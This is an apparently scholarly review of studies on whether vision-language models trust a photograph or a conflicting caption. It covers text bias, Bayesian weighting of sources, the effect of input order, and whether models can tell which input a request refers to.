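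The models drew mainly on the text of the examples, but this is a milder fault than the one Deng and colleagues found. The example captions accurately described their own photographs, and the models always had the photograph they needed to caption. Captions alone also show the length and style the user wants. The example images added little useful information, so the models could neglect them without trusting the text very much.

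Training can make models use the example images when a task depends on them. In *Watch and Learn* (2026), training a model on puzzles whose rule could only be worked out from the example images raised its score from 59.0 to 76.2. Training on the same puzzles with the rule written out and no examples raised it only to 61.5.

### Whether text-heavy training causes the bias

Deng and colleagues suggest that models favour text because they have seen so much more of it. Developers usually build a vision-language model on top of a language model, so its training contains far more text-only examples (N) than examples with images (M). The researchers assume that training minimises the average error over all N + M examples. Under further technical conditions, they derive an upper bound on the expected error for each kind of data, which is roughly

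text only: ε_text + M/(N + M) · ε_cross + g

with images: ε_image + N/(N + M) · ε_cross + g

Here ε_text and ε_image are the lowest errors the model could reach on each kind of data. ε_cross is the largest difference between the two errors that any settings could produce, and g shrinks as the total amount of data grows. If there are nine text-only examples for every one with an image, ε_cross has a weight of 0.1 in the first bound and 0.9 in the second. The guarantee for examples with images therefore weakens as the share of text-only examples grows.

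This doesn't explain why a model would rely on a caption over a photograph. The two arrive in the same prompt, so they make a single example with an image, and the second bound covers both. A high error on such examples could come from following the caption, misreading the photograph, or guessing. These are also only upper bounds, so a weaker guarantee for one kind of data doesn't mean that the model does worse on it.

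Deng and colleagues tried to reduce this reliance on text by training two of the models a little further on 1,000 examples, divided equally between text-only questions, image questions without added text, and image questions with matching, corrupted and irrelevant text. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on VQAv2 with corrupted text rose from 28.7% to 71.3%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's from 50.8% to 82.7%. Both lost about 5 points with matching text, so they had also come to rely somewhat less on good text. The benefit carried over unevenly to other tasks. On the mathematics problems, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with corrupted text rose only from 19.7% to 23.5%.

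A thousand examples are far too few to change the balance between text and images in a model's whole training. If they can remove most of the bias on one task, that balance cannot be sustaining the bias. It seems to matter more whether the model has seen examples in which the text and image conflict and the image is right.

The same model can also favour different sources on different tasks, which is a problem for the explanation. In *Grounding on Request*, Dassen, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave small models conflicting images and text without telling them which to use. When they swapped an object or other entity in ordinary photographs and captions, Qwen3.5-4B gave the text's answer 84% of the time. On a controlled test of colours, shapes, numbers and positions, it gave the image's answer 70% of the time and the text's answer 23%. The model's training was the same in both cases, so the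 amount of text in its training data cannot fully explain which source it favours.

Training on images may even add to the problem. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) compares how such training changes the probability of the desired answer when the model has the image and the request, and when it has only the request. The probability without the image often rose at least as much as the probability with it, so the model was learning to guess the answer from the request alone. This bias concerns prior knowledge, not false captions, but it suggests that adding more images to the training data will not help much if the answers are easy to guess from the words.

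Other explanations concern how images enter the language model. *When Language Overrules* (2025) notes that developers pair a language model trained on trillions of text tokens with a vision encoder trained on much less data. *MaLoRA* (2025) attributes the bias toward text to the attention keys of image tokens, which differ from those the language model learned to work with and so distort how it distributes attention. A test in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), which supplied the same passage once as text and once as a picture of the text, gives this kind of explanation some indirect support. Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the passage differently in the two forms even though it could transcribe the pictures almost perfectly, so poor reading cannot explain the difference.

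The bias does not always come from failing to see what is in the image, because a model can recognise the right answer and still write the wrong one. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, asked models to fill a gap in a sentence such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach". In the photograph, the women play soccer and the men play volleyball, but the wording suggests volleyball. Gemma 3 4B sometimes kept the wrong word it had chosen without the image. On those items, it still recognised the right activity 93% of the time when asked directly, but it rejected false pairings, such as the women playing volleyball, only 16% of the time. The misleading text in this test was the wording of the task, not a caption.

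### Newer models

Newer models have replaced all ten that Deng and colleagues tested, but their central finding still holds for many open models. False text that answers the question greatly reduced accuracy in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. Later work also supports their doubts about instructions. Dassen and colleagues found that telling a model to use the image did not reliably make its answer change when the image changed. The benefit of larger size has less support. On the science questions that Le and colleagues used, text favouring a wrong option lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score by 24 points at 3 billion parameters and by 44 points at 7 billion.

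The best proprietary models now resist most false captions, even when they write full descriptions. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) put two or three plausible false claims into the captions of 100 scientific charts and asked eight models to describe them. They measured the share of false claims for which the description followed the image rather than the caption.

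| Model | Share of false claims resisted |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.30 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 0.05 |

Oamen and colleagues attribute the low scores to instruction tuning, which they say teaches models to trust whatever context they receive. They argue that ability cannot explain why Gemma 3 resisted more than Phi-4, because Gemma 3 described charts less well. But in their own results Gemma 3 described charts better, scoring 69.1 out of 100 against Phi-4's 62.2. They also did not compare any model before and after instruction tuning. Dos Santos and colleagues did this for Idefics2 and found that instruction tuning made it rely less on the text of worked examples. Relying on worked examples is a different use of text, but the finding does not support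 the idea that instruction tuning always increases trust in context.

All eight models still wrote better descriptions with a partly false caption than with no caption, according to a score that penalises errors, omissions and unclear wording. Even Phi-4, which repeated nearly all the false claims, improved slightly, from 59.5 to 61.7. But the score covers the whole description, and a reader who needs one of the numbers the caption got wrong would be better off without the caption.

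## The view that no source wins in general

A third view is that neither source wins in general, and that how much a model relies on text depends on the model, the task and the quality of each source. Hua, Yun and Pavlick reported in 2025 that the favoured source differs between models. Dassen and colleagues later showed that it can also differ within a single model, as Qwen3.5-4B favoured the text on one task and the image on another.

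If that is right, the mixed results should follow a pattern. Making one source harder to use should shift a model's answers towards the other by a predictable amount.

### Harder questions

In *Mixed Signals*, Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025) built five sets of conflict pairs. In most of them, the text is a second version of what the image shows rather than a caption. For example, one set pairs a picture of a network of points joined by lines with a table of numbers describing the same network. The question is whether two points are connected, and the researchers edited the table to give the opposite answer from the picture. Other sets pair the plot of a curve with an altered formula, or a photograph with a paragraph that reverses an object's position. The researchers prompted the models to use both sources.

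The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the image minus the percentage that matched the text, so a negative number means the model favoured the text. It covers only items the model got right when image and text agreed.

| Model | Networks | Shape of a curve | Roots of a polynomial | Science questions | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +52.3 | −65.2 | +42.3 | +19.1 | +6.9 |
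| GPT-4o mini | +23.4 | −53.5 | +56.8 | −42.4 | −54.9 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | −7.8 | −53.9 | −29.4 | −46.4 | −71.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | +38.2 | −39.8 | −29.0 | −44.4 | −74.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | +37.5 | −7.8 | −44.4 | +6.0 | −71.9 |

Within a task, the source the models favoured also depended on difficulty. For networks with few lines, the models tended to follow the table of numbers, but with 32 lines or more, most of them relied entirely on the picture. For polynomials of degree 1, they strongly favoured the formula, and from degree 2 upwards they moved towards the plot. That shift was sensible because the plots marked the roots in red. GPT-4o found the roots 98.8% of the time from the plot alone and 34.7% from the formula alone.

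However, a preference for the easier source doesn't fully explain which source a model favours. GPT-4o did somewhat better with the image alone than with the altered text alone on networks (96.0% against 84.3%) and on the shape of a curve (92.5% against 90.2%). Yet when given both, it favoured the image by 52 points on networks and the text by 65 points on curves.

The set of photographs is the closest of the five to captioned images, and on that set four of the five models favoured the text by 55 points or more. The models are old, and most could rarely answer these questions from the photograph alone. Still, this result is a reason not to assume that the shift towards images on hard mathematics applies generally.

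### Blurring the image and scrambling the text

A more direct test is to change the quality of each source and keep the question the same. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) borrows this design from research on human perception, where people rely less on sight when the experimenter blurs what they see. The researchers tested four small open models on 2,765 conflict pairs with scanned documents, everyday photographs and real-world scenes such as streets. They reused Deng and colleagues' corrupted text for the documents and everyday photographs.

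The researchers used six levels of blur for each image, from none to heavy. They also replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the words in the text with random words from other passages. Combining these changes gave 36 versions of each image-text pair. For each version, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the text's answer and the image's answer, ignoring all other answers.

The chance that a model gave the text's answer rose along an S-shaped curve as the image became blurrier, and fell along a similar curve as the text became noisier. The position of the curve varied. With clean inputs, Qwen3.5-4B leaned towards the image on documents and towards the text on real-world scenes. On documents, even the mildest blur made it favour the text, probably because small print quickly becomes unreadable.

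Barua and colleagues explain these curves with a formula for the log-odds s, the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the text's answer is than the image's:

s = β_T · e_T + β_V · e_V + π₀

Here π₀ is the log-odds when the model has only the question, so it represents prior knowledge. The term e_T is how far the text alone moves the log-odds from that starting point, and e_V is how far the image alone moves them. Since the image supports the other answer, e_V is usually negative. The weights β_T and β_V measure how much each source counts when the model has both.

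By Bayes' rule, an observer who treats the two sources as independent multiplies the odds from each. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so for an ideal observer both weights equal 1. A biased observer gives one source more or less weight than that. The chance of the text's answer is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which produces the S shape.

In a hypothetical case with the bench photograph, a model finds "red" and "green" equally likely without the photograph or the caption. The caption alone makes "red" 50 times as likely as "green", so e_T is ln 50, or 3.91. The photograph alone makes "green" 20 times as likely as "red", so e_V is −3.00. An ideal observer would add these to get 0.91, which gives "red" a 71% chance. Qwen3.5-4B's weights on documents were about 0.54 for text and 0.82 for images. With those weights, s is 0.54 · 3.91 − 0.82 · 3.00, or about −0.34, and the chance of "red" is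 41%. If the photograph is then blurred so that it makes "green" only 3 times as likely as "red", the chance of "red" rises to 77% with the same weights.

With the clear photograph, the model's most likely answer is still "green", although the caption raises the chance of "red" from 5% to 41%. If a model ignored the text, β_T in this formula would be zero. The lowest weight on text that Barua and colleagues found was 0.43, for Qwen3.5-4B on everyday photographs.

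### How well the formula fits

The researchers estimated the weights from pairs in which at most one source was degraded, then predicted the models' preferences for new pairs in which both were degraded. For three of the four models, the predictions accounted for 80% to 86% of the variation. A simpler rule, in which the model follows whichever source makes it more confident, accounted for only 45% to 61%. Blending the two sources would also produce the tendency Deng and colleagues observed for models to follow the source that makes them more confident.

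The weights also carried over to other kinds of damage. In one test, the researchers blacked out parts of the image and made the text vaguer without scrambling it. A passage about a skier, for example, first described the brand name on the skis as clearly visible, then as faintly visible, and finally didn't mention a brand. The old weights predicted the results almost exactly as well as weights fitted to the new data. This is good evidence that the strength of a source is separate from the weight a model gives it.

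| Model | Weight on text divided by weight on image | Strength of clean text divided by strength of clean image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.06 to 1.45 | 1.36 to 2.66 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 to 1.27 | 1.41 to 3.77 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.56 to 0.68 | 1.44 to 2.88 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.56 to 0.65 | 1.86 to 3.07 |

The ranges cover the three kinds of image. Clean text was the stronger source in every case, because its answer is written out, whereas the model has to work out the image's answer. Two of the models still gave text much less weight than images. A model can therefore follow the text more often than the image and still give it less weight, which is hard to reconcile with "blind faith". The larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 gave text less relative weight than the small ones did.

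The models depart from the formula. The formula accounts for only 69% of the variation in Gemma 3 4B, whose probabilities also depend heavily on details such as capital letters. In Qwen3.5-4B, prior knowledge counts for only about half to two thirds of what Bayes' rule requires. Nearly all the fitted weights are below 1, so the models react less to each source when the sources are combined than when it appears alone. Noise in the measurements of single items may explain part of this, because the weights come closer to 1 when the researchers fit averages. But even then, Qwen3.5-4B's weight on text stays between 0.55 and 0.70.

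The formula also takes the weights as given, so it doesn't explain why one model discounts text and another doesn't. It predicts a model's preference between two short answers, not what the model would write in a description. When the models reasoned before choosing between the two answers, their choice agreed with the measured preference in 75% to 82% of the cases where they chose consistently.

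### Equal damage, different effects

In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) degraded one source at a time and kept the other clean. They tested the same items at four levels of legibility, from clean to heavily degraded. They degraded the images with blur and visual noise, and the text by deleting or replacing up to 35% of the characters. The prompt called the inputs Source A and Source B, and the researchers alternated which label the image received.

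They tested two kinds of conflict. In the first, a picture of one arithmetic word problem accompanied the text of a different problem. In the second, a chart and a written report gave different answers to the same question, such as a poverty rate of 11.8% in the chart and 14.8% in the report. The table shows how far each model moved towards the clean source when the other source went from clean to heavily degraded. The figures are median changes in log-probability per word or word piece of the answer.

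| Model | Arithmetic, image degraded | Arithmetic, text degraded | Charts, chart degraded | Charts, report degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics3-8B | 0.75 | 4.84 | 7.38 | 4.48 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.02 | 1.98 | 2.75 | 1.51 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.06 | 1.40 | 3.45 | 2.56 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.06 | 1.19 | 2.96 | 1.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.86 | 1.01 | 3.24 | 1.78 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.01 | 0.65 | 1.98 | 1.59 |

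On arithmetic, damaging the text mattered more than damaging the image for every model except Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for which the difference was close to zero. On charts, damaging the image mattered more for all six models. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar pattern in the written answers of two newer proprietary models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most recent models in any of these studies. Both reacted more to damage to the chart than to the report, and GPT-5.6-Luna reacted more to damaged text on arithmetic. InternVL2-8B was an exception, because its written answers changed more when the report was damaged than when the chart was.

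The most likely reason for the reversal is that the models' initial reliance on text differed between the two tasks. A model that already follows the text most of the time can't follow it much more when the image gets worse. With both sources clean, GPT-5.6-Luna followed the text in about 60% to 66% of the arithmetic answers that matched one of the sources. On charts, it followed the report in only 3.5% of such answers, even after light damage to the chart. So the experiment mostly shows that models rely on text for arithmetic and on the image for charts.

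It is less clear why their starting points differ. Ghosh and colleagues got the same result when they replaced each chart with a picture of a plain table containing the same numbers, so bars and lines are not the cause. The result also held when they adjusted for how much each kind of damage lowered a model's accuracy with that source alone. But the two tasks differ in other ways. Each arithmetic pair contains two unrelated problems, while the chart and the report answer the same question. The report also lists the relevant figure among others, so the model has to find it.

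### The order and form of the inputs

How much a model relies on a source can change even when the quality of the sources stays the same. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* tested 13 models with passages that contradicted the models' prior beliefs, presented either as text or as a picture of the text. On each of two datasets, nine of the 13 models adopted the passage's answer more often when it came as a picture, though for most of them the difference was small.

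The researchers then gave the models one passage as text and another as a picture, each supporting a different wrong answer. They measured the preference as

100 · (image − text) / (image + text)

where "image" and "text" are the shares of items on which the model gave that source's answer three times out of three. A score of 100 means that the model only ever followed the picture, and −100 that it only followed the text. Six of the models show the range of results on one of the datasets, ConflictQA.

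| Model | Picture first, text last | Text first, picture last |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +79 | +85 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2 | +63 |
| GPT-4o | +4 | −19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −69 | +74 |
| InternVL3-8B | −93 | +59 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | −95 | −95 |

Swapping the order reversed the preference of eight of the 13 models on this dataset, and seven of those eight favoured whichever source came last. On the other dataset, where the two passages differed only in the answer, six models switched. Li, Wang and colleagues found that the last source had the same advantage with photographs and false text. Order may also affect the weights in Barua and colleagues' study, which always put the image before the text.

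How a model prepares its images also matters. When the researchers cut up the images for Qwen2.5-VL the way LLaVA does, Qwen2.5-VL's score for single passages fell from +10 to −37, close to LLaVA's −35. The opposite change had little effect on LLaVA.

The images in this study are pictures of text, which give an answer as directly as the text itself. A preference for them is therefore weak evidence about whether a model would favor a photograph over its caption. The study does show that a preference measured in only one order may not hold when the order is reversed.

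### Descriptions of scientific charts

The tests so far all used short answers. The main test on open-ended descriptions is SciFigBench, Oamen and colleagues' set of 250 charts from scientific papers. GPT-4o made partly false captions by keeping about 70% of each original caption correct and inserting about 290 false claims in total. These claims concern secondary details. Some give a number that is 20% to 40% off, and others reverse a comparison, ranking or trend. Oamen and colleagues prompted the models to describe what each chart visually showed.

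GPT-4o also judged the results. For each false claim, it compared the description with two statements in random order, one taken from the caption and one true of the chart. It chose the statement that better matched the description, or recorded that the description didn't address the point. These judgements produced the resistance scores in the previous section, which range from 0.05 for Phi-4 to 0.89 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

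Claims that a description leaves out don't count in the score. If a caption contains three false claims, and a description gets one of those details right and omits the other two, it scores one out of one. A model could therefore score well by saying little. The rule can also make a weak model look worse. A model that reads charts poorly may mention a detail mainly because the caption supplied it, in which case most of the claims that count will be copied ones. Phi-4 followed the caption on 95% of the false claims it mentioned, which may be far fewer than 95% of all the false claims. With the original captions, its descriptions lost about twelve times as many points for omissions as GPT-5.2's did.

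The score also doesn't distinguish a model that resists the captions from one that ignores them. Oamen and colleagues' overall quality scores, out of 100, give some indication of whether the models used the captions at all.

| Model | No caption | Partly false caption | Original caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.6 | 91.3 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.3 | 91.3 | 90.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82.0 | 84.8 | 81.4 |
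| Qwen3-VL-235B | 82.6 | 83.4 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.5 | 83.0 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 77.3 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.9 | 70.9 | 69.1 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 59.5 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Gemma 3 gained 10 points from a partly false caption, so it clearly used the text. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gained about 2 points, which is weaker evidence that they used it.

Six of the eight models scored higher with the partly false caption than with the original one. The comparison is rough because the last column covers all 250 charts and the others only 100. The false captions may also contain more true detail than the originals, because GPT-4o wrote them using an expert's description of the chart. In that case, the table shows that a detailed caption helps even if part of it is wrong, but it is weaker evidence of how much harm the false parts do. GPT-4o was also the judge, and it was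 poor at noticing invented content. Human reviewers found it in 30 of the 120 descriptions they checked, and GPT-4o flagged only two of those 30.

### Why the studies disagree

How the researchers wrote the text probably explains more of the disagreement than anything else. Deng and colleagues used text that directly supports a particular wrong answer. Barua and colleagues measured the same passages and found them stronger than the clean images for all four models. Pezeshkpour and colleagues altered formulas and tables by hand or by rule, so a model had to calculate before it could get an answer from the text. But their photographs came with paragraphs that stated the answer in words, and on these all models but GPT-4o favored the text. Le and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, since false text did serious harm only when it supported one of the answer choices.

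The prompts also differed. Deng and colleagues warned that the text might be wrong, Pezeshkpour and colleagues asked the models to use both sources, and Ghosh and colleagues told them that the sources conflicted and that neither took priority. Oamen and colleagues asked about the image. Ghosh and colleagues also compared their neutral prompt with one that presented the text as the problem and the image as an attachment. On arithmetic, the neutral prompt almost eliminated the difference between the effects of damaging the text and damaging the image for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For the other four models in the comparison, the difference changed much less and never reversed. Wording can account for some of the disagreement, but it can't explain why Phi-4 copied captions when asked what the chart showed.

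The choice of models matters too, and the studies agree fairly well on this. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, also called LLaVA-v1.6-7B, followed text most in Deng and colleagues' tests and favoured text in either order in the other study. Claude Sonnet rarely followed false text in Deng and colleagues' tests, and a later version favoured images in the other study. A study that tests mainly small open models will therefore tend to find more reliance on text than one that tests the leading proprietary models. Newer models do not always favour images, though, since GPT-5.6-Luna favoured text on arithmetic.

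The view that no source wins in general is therefore well supported, but much of the support comes from tasks unlike captioning. When a plain sentence supplied with a photograph gives a wrong answer, most of the small open models tested still tend to follow the sentence. The bench photograph's caption says "red" about as directly as text can, so a model's answer would depend largely on how clearly it can see the umbrella and how much weight it gives to images.

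## Whether models know which input a request refers to

Suppose a photograph shows a green umbrella, the caption calls it red, and a user asks the model to describe only the image. To comply, the model must be able to tell that "green" came from the photograph and "red" from the caption. Hua and colleagues call this ability source-modality monitoring, adapting psychologists' term for how people keep track of where a memory came from. A model that answers "red" may have failed to identify the source, or it may have identified it and followed the caption anyway. Labelling the inputs more clearly might fix the first problem but not the second.

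### Asking about one source at a time

Hua and colleagues gave models a photograph with a caption that described a different scene, and asked about one of the two, for example "What is in the image?" or "What does the caption say?" Because each question named its source, only one answer was right. Deng and colleagues had asked questions that either source could answer, so their results show which source a model prefers. Hua and colleagues put the image first in half of the prompts and the caption first in the other half, so that a model could not score well by relying on order.

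The photographs came from two public collections, Flickr30k and MSCOCO, in which each picture has five captions written by people. Because a randomly chosen caption might fit the photograph by accident, the researchers converted captions into vectors and compared them by cosine similarity, which is near 0 for unrelated sentences and 1 for identical ones. They used a caption only if its similarity to each of the photograph's own five captions was below 0.2. People checked 20 pairs in each of five similarity bands and found that none of the pairs below 0.2 matched, compared with 16 of the 20 above 0.8.

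Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, labeled each answer as reporting the image, the caption or neither. Its labels matched people's on 88 of 100 answers. Most disagreements were over vague answers such as "a girl". People labeled 13 answers "neither", and the model labeled 11 of those as reporting the image or the caption, usually the image. Many of the vague answers came from older models, so these errors probably matter less for the stronger models.

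The main measure is selectivity:

S = (n_requested − n_other) / (n_requested + n_other)

Here n_requested is the number of answers that report the source named in the question, and n_other is the number that report the other source. If 81 answers out of 100 report the requested source, 9 report the other and 10 report neither, selectivity is (81 − 9)/(81 + 9), or 0.8. A model that always reported the image, or always reported the caption, would score 1 on questions about that source and −1 on questions about the other, for an average of zero.

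Of the 11 open models tested, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored nearly 1. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, and every model except InstructBLIP-7B scored above zero. Hua and colleagues suspect that InstructBLIP scored below zero because it always receives the image first, which might bias it towards one source. But a constant bias would average out to a score of about zero unless the model gave usable answers to one question more often than to the other.

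Models that wrap the image in special marker tokens outperformed those that don't. The markers may not be the reason, because most of the models without them are older. The researchers therefore tested the effect of changing the markers within individual models.

### Changing the labels

The experiment used Qwen2.5-VL-32B, Gemma 3 12B and InternVL3-14B. In the ordinary prompt, marker tokens surround the image and the label "Caption:" precedes the text. The table compares the results with those expected if a model relied only on these labels, or only on the difference between image content and text content.

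| Change to the prompt | Expected if only labels matter | Expected if only content matters | Selectivity found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up labels, such as "Dax" and "Wug" | Near 1 | Near 0 | Near 1 in two models, well above 0 in InternVL3 |
| Labels removed | Near 0 | Near 1 | Lower, but above 0 |
| Labels swapped | Near −1 | Near 1 | Lower, but above 0 |

When the labels were made up, the models were asked what "Dax" contained. Nothing about a photograph makes it a "Dax", so the models had to connect each label to the content beside it. Their success shows that they can use labels, so if selectivity drops when a label is removed, the missing label is probably the cause.

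The models still showed some selectivity without the labels, so they did not depend on them entirely. Swapping the labels put "Caption:" before the image and the image's markers before the text. If the labels had overridden the content, the models would have reported the caption when asked for the image, and vice versa. Overall they did not, so the content had more influence than the labels when the two conflicted.

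The next experiment examined how labels affect the model's answers. The researchers ran the normal prompt, which includes labels, and saved the model's activations at the positions of the image and the caption's words. They then ran the prompt without labels and replaced the activations at those positions with the saved ones. This prompt contained no labels, but the saved caption activations had been computed with a label in front of the caption. On questions about the caption, selectivity rose from near zero to about 0.6 in Gemma and Qwen, which means that about 80% of the usable answers reported the caption, up from about half. InternVL3 improved less.

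This shows that a label changes how the model represents the words that follow it, and is not only a marker that the model looks up when it answers. Some of the label's effect may still depend on the label itself, since the saved activations did not fully restore selectivity.

Hua and colleagues also trained two vectors, one to add to the image's activations and one to add to the caption's, to make the models report the source they were not asked about. Adding the vectors at the labels in early and middle layers pushed Qwen's selectivity close to −1, and adding them to the content itself also pushed it below zero. Information about the source is therefore present in both places and affects the answer. However, the effect was not entirely specific to those places, since adding a vector at the first or last token of the prompt also caused many wrong attributions in two of the three models.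 The altered models also wrote garbled sentences, such as "Yellow waiting at stop benches some."

### Why captions are harder to identify than images

Removing or swapping the labels hurt performance almost only on questions about the caption. The models still reported the image reliably, but their selectivity for the caption fell to near zero, and below zero for InternVL3. A tendency to default to the image may explain part of this difference, but it can't explain all of it, because a model that always described the image would have scored −1 on the caption questions.

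The main reason is probably that image tokens and text tokens have very different vectors. Hua and colleagues compared the vectors that enter the language model's first layer and found an average cosine similarity of 0.33 between two image tokens, 0.10 between two caption tokens, and only 0.02 between an image token and a caption token. A model can therefore recognise an image without a label. A caption, however, is one of several pieces of text in the input, including the question, and nothing in a sentence such as "A brown dog jumps in the air" marks it as a caption. The probe that separated image tokens from caption tokens without error doesn't show that a model can find the caption, because the probe did not have to separate the caption from the other text.

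"Caption" is also ambiguous. Even with the labels in place, Qwen2.5-VL-32B once answered a question about the caption by quoting a slogan on a building in the photograph. Another time it defined a caption as a brief description of an image. When asked about a caption that described two women at a counter, Gemma 3 12B described the animals in the photograph as if that were the caption. These answers suggest that the models sometimes took the word to mean writing inside the picture, or any description of it.

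The researchers tested the effect of the word "caption" by replacing it with "text" or "document" in both the label and the question. With "text", removing or swapping the labels had little effect on Qwen and Gemma and a somewhat larger effect on InternVL3. With "caption" and "document", the same changes sharply reduced selectivity in all three models. Any words in the prompt count as text, so a model can recognize the text without the label. A single sentence does not look much like a document, so only the label identifies it as one. Hua and colleagues add that documents can contain pictures, which makes the word a weaker clue for telling text from images.

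If images are easy to identify because they differ from everything else in the prompt, adding a second image should make them harder to identify. *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested this with 500 pairs of images. The model had to choose between a correct caption for one image, a caption for the other, and a caption that mixed the two. It favoured the correct caption when it had only one image, but its preference was near chance when it had both. *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling* (2026) found that the marker tokens around each image help models keep images apart but do not fully prevent mixing. Labels seem to matter most when the sources are of the same kind, such as two images or two pieces of text.

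### Ignoring a caption that has no label

Suppose a user pastes the bench photograph's caption below the picture without a label and adds, "Describe this photograph and ignore the caption." The model may be unable to tell reliably that the pasted sentences are the caption. It could treat "Joan holds a red umbrella" as information from the user and think "the caption" means a sign on the library. Its description would then follow the pasted text, even though the model had ignored what it took to be the caption.

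"Describe only the image" should work better, because models can usually identify the image without a label. "Ignore the text" also refers to a kind of input, but "the text" could include the library's sign or the request itself. The simplest precaution is to label the pasted sentences "Caption:" and use the same word in the instruction.

This advice goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Hua and colleagues asked models to report a source but did not ask them to ignore one. When they removed the word "Caption:", they also removed the image's markers, which a chat program would normally keep. An unlabelled caption may therefore cause less trouble in ordinary use than in their experiment.

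A text-only study supports the general point and covers more recent models. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) asked 20 models to edit a pasted text followed by a casual remark from the user. They counted how often the remark's content ended up in the edited text. In one case, "I barely slept last night" reappeared in a revised technical question as "After a sleepless night". The table shows the percentage of 300 examples in which this happened for five of the models.

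| Model | Remark on the next line | Remark after a blank line | Markers around pasted text | Markers and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3 | 32.3 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.0 | 36.7 | 11.7 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 41.3 | 47.3 | 28.0 | 12.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 66.7 | 72.3 | 35.3 | 0.3 |

A blank line did not significantly help any of the 20 models, and it made three significantly worse. Markers helped 19 of the 20. Adding an instruction to leave out anything outside the markers brought the rate to zero or close to it in most models. Panthi and colleagues did not test such an instruction without markers, which would have been the closest parallel to telling a model to ignore an unlabelled caption.

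The models also mixed the two sources more often when the remark suited the pasted text. When the researchers replaced the casual remark with one in the style of the text, such as a code comment after a piece of code, Claude Opus 4.8's rate of mixing them rose from 19% to 56%. The new remarks differed in meaning as well as style, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Either way, a caption and a user's own remark about the same photograph can be very similar, so models may find them especially hard to separate.

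Some software now marks pasted text so that the model can distinguish it from typed text. One version of the chat box in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, does this for long passages. The marking doesn't help if the user writes a whole message elsewhere and pastes it in.

### Failing to identify and failing to obey

When a model follows a caption despite an instruction to judge from the image, the output alone doesn't show whether the model failed to identify which input was the caption. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MoGround*, gave seven open models questions that only the image could answer, along with irrelevant captions. On the main test, adding the caption turned 7.6% of previously correct answers into wrong ones. On a harder set, with captions written to steer the model towards a wrong option, the figure was 27.4%. Telling the models that the caption might be irrelevant,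 and to judge from the image if the two disagreed, did not reduce these figures, which were then 8.3% and 29.9%.

Zhou and colleagues do not say whether the prompt labelled the caption, so the models may not have known what the instruction referred to. The instruction's wording also suited the main test poorly, because the captions in that test did not disagree with the image. A model could have identified the caption, found no disagreement and still let an irrelevant detail affect its answer.

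When models answer from the wrong source, they have probably, in many cases, registered which source the request referred to. In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked the two competing answers through the layers of open models instructed to use one source. In the failed cases, attention still shifted the balance towards the requested source on average, but the other answer won. Strengthening 30 attention heads corrected up to about 60% of the failures. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) had also found heads that promote answers from the requested source. Because the attention shift is an average, the models may still have failed to register the requested source in some individual cases.

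The source-monitoring experiments don't establish whether current models can tell which input a request refers to, or whether models can do so with ordinary captions. All 11 models tested were open, and the best proprietary models may be better at identifying an unlabelled caption. The captions also described completely different scenes from the photographs. A model that can tell a caption about a dog from a photograph of a train may still fail to identify which source supplied the colour of Joan's umbrella when the caption and the photograph agree on almost everything else.

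A better test would use captions with one wrong detail, such as calling an umbrella red when it is another colour in the photograph. Each caption would be shown with and without a label. The model would answer two separate requests: "What colour is the umbrella according to the caption?" and "Describe the photograph and ignore the caption." If it wrote "red" in the description mainly when it also got the first question wrong, and a label fixed both errors, then most of the time it failed to ignore the caption because it had not identified it. If it correctly reported the colours in both the caption and the photograph but still wrote "red" in the description, identification would probably not be the problem.

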